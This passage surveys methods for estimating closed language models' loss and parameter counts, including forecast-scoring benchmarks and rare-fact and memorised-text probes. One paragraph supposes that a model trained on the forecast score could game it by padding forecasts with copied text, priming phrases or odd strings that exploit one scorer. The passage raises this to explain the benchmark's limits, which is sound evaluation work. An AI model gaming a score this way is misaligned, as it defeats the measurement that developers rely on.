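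First guesses alone leave a wide range of possible entropies. With 27 symbols and 80% of first guesses right, the entropy could be as low as 0.4 bits, if the player is certain at 60% of positions and has two equally likely options at the rest. It could be as high as 1.66 bits, if every wrong guess leaves the other 26 symbols equally likely. Shannon used the full guess counts to narrow this range to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

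### Asking for probabilities

Evaluators can also ask for the probabilities themselves. Mahoney describes a 1978 experiment in which Cover and King had people bet on the next letter. Individual players' bets implied between 1.3 and 1.7 bits per character, and Mahoney thinks these figures are too high because people overrate unlikely events.

Chat models can state percentages when asked. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a prompt that has a model reason about a question, list fewer than five possible answers, always including "None of the above", and assign them confidences that add up to 1. An evaluator could use the same format for the next word in a text and take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. Words outside the list would again need extra bits, and the loss would be infinite if the model gave a probability of zero to the word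 that occurs.

Stated percentages may also differ from the probabilities a model uses. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the two on survey questions. In its illustrative example, a question about the importance of family, the second option has a next-token probability of 65% but a stated probability of 35%. If that option were the true continuation, the loss would be 0.62 bits by the first figure and 1.51 by the second. Both papers deal with answers to questions, so it is unknown how well stated percentages would work on running text.

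### Forecasts scored by an open model

A closed model can also write a forecast, and an open model can supply the probabilities. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) tests this on equations from recent papers. The closed model reads part of a paper and the beginning of an equation, then writes a forecast of what comes next. The open model, called the scorer, assigns a probability to the true ending, once with the forecast in its prompt and once without.

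Let X be the text the scorer sees, Z the forecast, Y the true ending and T the number of tokens in Y. The lift of the forecast under scorer J is

$$\Delta_J(X,Z,Y)=\frac1T\log p_J(Y\mid X,Z)-\frac1T\log p_J(Y\mid X)$$

The forecast's score is the number of nats per token by which it lowers the scorer's loss on the true ending. The scorer's prompt contains the equation twice. The first copy ends with the forecast, and the second stops where the forecast began. If the forecast was right, a scorer that repeats the first copy will give the true ending a high probability.

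Ranard's main score limits the penalty for any single token. If $\lambda_t$ is the log probability of token t, the score is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(\lambda_t,-2)$$

The score clips each token's log probability at −2, so it treats any token with a probability below about 14% as if it had that probability. After several tokens have matched the forecast, the scorer assigns a high probability to the rest matching too. Without clipping, a single departure could then lower the score by more than the whole forecast raised it, even if the forecast and the actual text were mathematically equivalent.

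In one of Ranard's small examples, the true ending is X + A + B and the forecast is X + B + A. The forecast is wrong about the second symbol, but after the A, the scorer gives the final B a probability of 99%. The average log probability is −0.71 without clipping and −0.41 with it, compared with −1.54 for no forecast and −0.01 for an exact one. With clipping, the score no longer corresponds to a file size, because a token with a probability of 10% counts the same as one with a probability of one in a million.

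The benchmark consists of 1,363 cuts in equations from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. A program made each cut at an operator or relation sign in the middle third of an equation, leaving an ending of 50 to 400 characters. The closed models received the preceding 10,000 characters of the paper. Ranard used two scorers, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion.

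A forecast might help merely by giving the scorer more text to read. The main control therefore replaces it with about the same amount of the paper's own text from just before the equation. The table shows the clipped lift over this control:

| Model and reasoning effort | Reasoning tokens | Lift with Qwen3-8B | Lift with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 4,790 | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 1,664 | 0.197 | 0.165 |
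| GPT-5.5, low | 466 | 0.191 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, medium | about 284 | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low | about 101 | 0.178 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high | 2,683 | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, medium | 1,519 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low | 376 | 0.080 | 0.049 |

Both scorers ranked the nine settings in the same order. More reasoning always helped, but with quickly diminishing returns. With Qwen as the scorer, GPT-5.5's first 466 reasoning tokens added 0.025 to its lift, and the next 4,300 added only 0.010. Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 nano scored far below GPT-5.5 without reasoning. Opus 4.7 scored between GPT-5.5 without reasoning and GPT-5.5 at low effort, though Ranard warns against treating this as a calibrated comparison between companies.

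The order holds only for averages over many equations. With Qwen as the scorer, GPT-5.5 did better at high effort than at medium effort on just 39% of the cuts. Without clipping, forecasts from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, made the true endings less likely than the control did.

### Which skills the forecasts measure

To test how much of the lift comes from real prediction, Ranard used a harder control, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to predict equation endings from the preceding text alone and testing it on papers it hadn't trained on. The ordinary Qwen3-8B still beat the fine-tuned version by 0.082 nats per token (standard error 0.013) when given GPT-5.5's forecasts, but not when given GPT-5.4 nano's. Much of the lift from nano's forecasts could therefore come from preparing the scorer for the task, which fine-tuning does just as well.

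On a larger subset of 731 cuts, GPT-5.5's forecasts at high effort raised the score by 0.298 over an empty prompt. Three times the usual amount of recent text raised it by 0.164. Giving the scorer the true ending raised it by 0.569, the largest gain that could reasonably be expected, and the forecasts provided about half of that.

A model can score well by deriving the next line of an argument, but also by knowing how physicists format equations and which symbols they prefer. Reasoning might improve either skill, and the benchmark doesn't separate them. Choosing harder equations may help. On the 20% of cuts where GPT-5.5 without reasoning did worst, the gap between high and low reasoning effort grew from 0.010 to 0.018, although Ranard noticed this only after seeing half the data.

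A model trained to maximise the score might cheat by filling the forecast with text copied from the paper, or with phrases that prepare the scorer for the right kind of equation. The controls cover these two strategies, but not a model that adds such phrases to a genuine forecast or discovers strange strings that happen to work on a particular scorer. Testing for these would require optimising forecasts against a fixed scorer, which Ranard did not do.

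Longer passages are harder to score because there are too many good ways to write the next few paragraphs of a paper. In a second test on 661 cuts between blocks of text, forecasts of about 1,800 characters still helped, but mostly near the beginning of the hidden passage, and the effect of reasoning effort became noisy.

A forecast is a single guess, which also limits how closely the lift could follow loss. A model that gives two endings equal probability still has to choose one, while its loss would also reflect the probability it gave the other. However, a forecast can include the results of long reasoning, which an ordinary loss measurement leaves out.

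### Estimating size from rare facts

Questions about obscure facts test what a model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters can store 450 gigabytes. A fact that can't be worked out from anything else takes up some of this space, so knowing more such facts requires more parameters.

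Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this idea to estimate the sizes of closed models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway, a harder one asks when Hunan Normal University was founded, and one of the hardest asks which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into. Another 345 questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of related work. Li used six models of increasing strength to set the levels, assigning most questions to the level of the weakest model that could answer them.

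If A is a model's average score over the seven levels and N is its size in billions of parameters, the method fits a straight line to open models and then solves it for the size of a closed one:

$$A=\alpha\log_{10}N+\beta,\qquad \hat N=10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounted for 91.7% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.917). The fitted line gave estimates of about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 4 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7.

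Small choices in scoring can change these size estimates a great deal. In the revised version of the paper, a tenfold increase in size adds only 15.9 percentage points to the score, so one extra point raises the estimated size by 16%.

### The scoring floor and the faulty questions

The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal. A small model that got 5% of the questions on a hard level right, got 85% wrong and declined the rest would score −80% on that level. Sturb and LawrenceC, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, re-analysed the results and found that the code replaced such negative scores with zero, although the text described them as unchanged.

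This floor mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more often because they know less. Raising the lower end of the line flattened it, so the high scores of closed models correspond to much larger sizes.

Sturb and LawrenceC also found questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else. Removing the floor and 131 such questions reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models, and had little trust in the new figure either.

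Li's revision removes 89 questions and drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. With 93 open models, R² is 0.910. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The revised paper also gives the results under other scoring rules:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² on open models | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
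|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect | 0.910 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.936 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 | No | 0.931 | 3.0 trillion |
| 1 | Yes | 0.934 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | No | 0.830 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | No | 0.723 | 0.97 trillion |

A good fit to open models isn't enough to choose between the rules. With a quarter-point penalty, the rules with and without a floor fit almost equally well, but their size estimates differ by 1.1 trillion parameters. Even the original rule, which has a full-point penalty and a floor, now gives about half the size it gave in the first version.

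Refusals cause another large error in the size estimates. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth level, Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. On Li's line, a gap of 21.5 points corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. Li attributes most of the gap to the newer model's caution and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

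Open models show similar errors in both directions. The line gives about 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li concludes that the method can give only a rough size and ranking.

The re-analysis did support the finding that, among open models of the same size, newer ones score barely higher than older ones on recall of rare facts. Li estimates a gain of 0.13 points per month, which is not statistically different from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models of a fixed size gained about two points per month. Recall of rare facts therefore misses much of the recent progress in reasoning and is a poor substitute for a general measure of ability.

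### Estimating size from famous texts

Nikolić also infers a model's size from what it has memorised, but tests recall of exact wording instead of facts. The test uses 37 famous texts that nearly every large training set contains, including *Alice in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution. Larger models remember more of them word for word. The test therefore relies on memorisation, whereas post-cutoff evaluation uses new text to keep memorisation out of the score.

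For each text, Nikolić took 100 extracts at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and asked the model for the next word using five differently worded prompts per extract. The model got credit for an extract if any of the five prompts produced the right word. Four obscure recent texts served as a baseline. Each model received 123,000 prompts in total, all with reasoning turned off.

The result is a list of 444 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić reduced the list to one number z, the weighted combination that varies most between models, and fitted the size in billions of parameters:

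$$\hat N=41.18\,e^{0.62\,z}$$

This fit had an R² of 0.95 on 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, the estimate of its size was always within a factor of two of the true value.

All 19 are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The formula underestimated the size of 15 of the 16 mixtures that Nikolić tested, so Nikolić reports only lower bounds. One is half of the formula's estimate, and the other is the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly outscores. The higher of the two was a correct lower bound for all 16 mixtures, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

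The method assumes that all developers train on these texts to about the same extent. Nikolić supports this by showing that the ranking of famous texts from easiest to hardest is similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.91), while the ranking of obscure texts varies much more (0.43). But rankings of only four obscure texts are bound to be noisy, and the rankings of famous texts could be similar because some are more repetitive than others. A developer could also train a model not to reproduce famous books, which would make the model look smaller.

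The two methods give very different pictures of some closed models:

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 0.68–6.9 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.50–5.1 trillion | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.33–3.4 trillion | 163 billion | 111 billion |

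Nikolić's lower bounds are compatible with Li's estimates, but their rankings conflict. GPT-4.1 is the largest of the three models by Li's method and the smallest by Nikolić's formula. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4.1 almost never declines to answer, which helps when wrong answers aren't penalized. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.2 trillion parameters.

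### Calibrating the methods against loss

Each of these methods measures something different, and the researchers checked them against different things:

| Method | What it measures | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Order of a model's guesses | The exact loss of one small model |
| Stated probabilities | Confidence a model reports | Next-token probabilities on survey answers |
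| Scored forecasts | Prediction after reasoning | Controls made from the same papers |
| Rare facts | Stored facts | The sizes of 93 open models |
| Famous texts | Memorised wording | The sizes of 19 dense open models |

Apart from Mahoney's simulation, no published work appears to have calibrated any of these indirect measures against held-out loss. Estimating loss from a model's size doesn't help. The curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to base models gives a compression rate of about 5.6% for a model with 4.7 trillion parameters, and between 5.5% and 5.7% across Li's whole interval for GPT-5.5's size. Models usually fall farther from the curve than the width of that range, so even exact parameter counts would be little help in predicting how two very large models differ in loss. These estimates also assume that the curve holds for models more than 100 times as large as any that Tan and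 colleagues tested.

A direct calibration would use open models that have both a base and a tuned version. Researchers could measure the base versions' loss on recent text, give the tuned versions the same forecasts and quizzes as closed models, and see how well the tuned versions' scores predict the base versions' loss. They would need to compare models of similar size, since loss and memory both improve with size. They should also hold out one developer's models at a time, since a closed model always comes from a developer whose training methods are partly unknown.

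Ranard's benchmark would be the easiest to test in this way. Open models could write forecasts for the same 1,363 equations, and researchers could measure those models' exact loss on the true endings. Running the models with reasoning off would show whether lift follows loss, and running them again with reasoning on would show how much reasoning changes the ranking.
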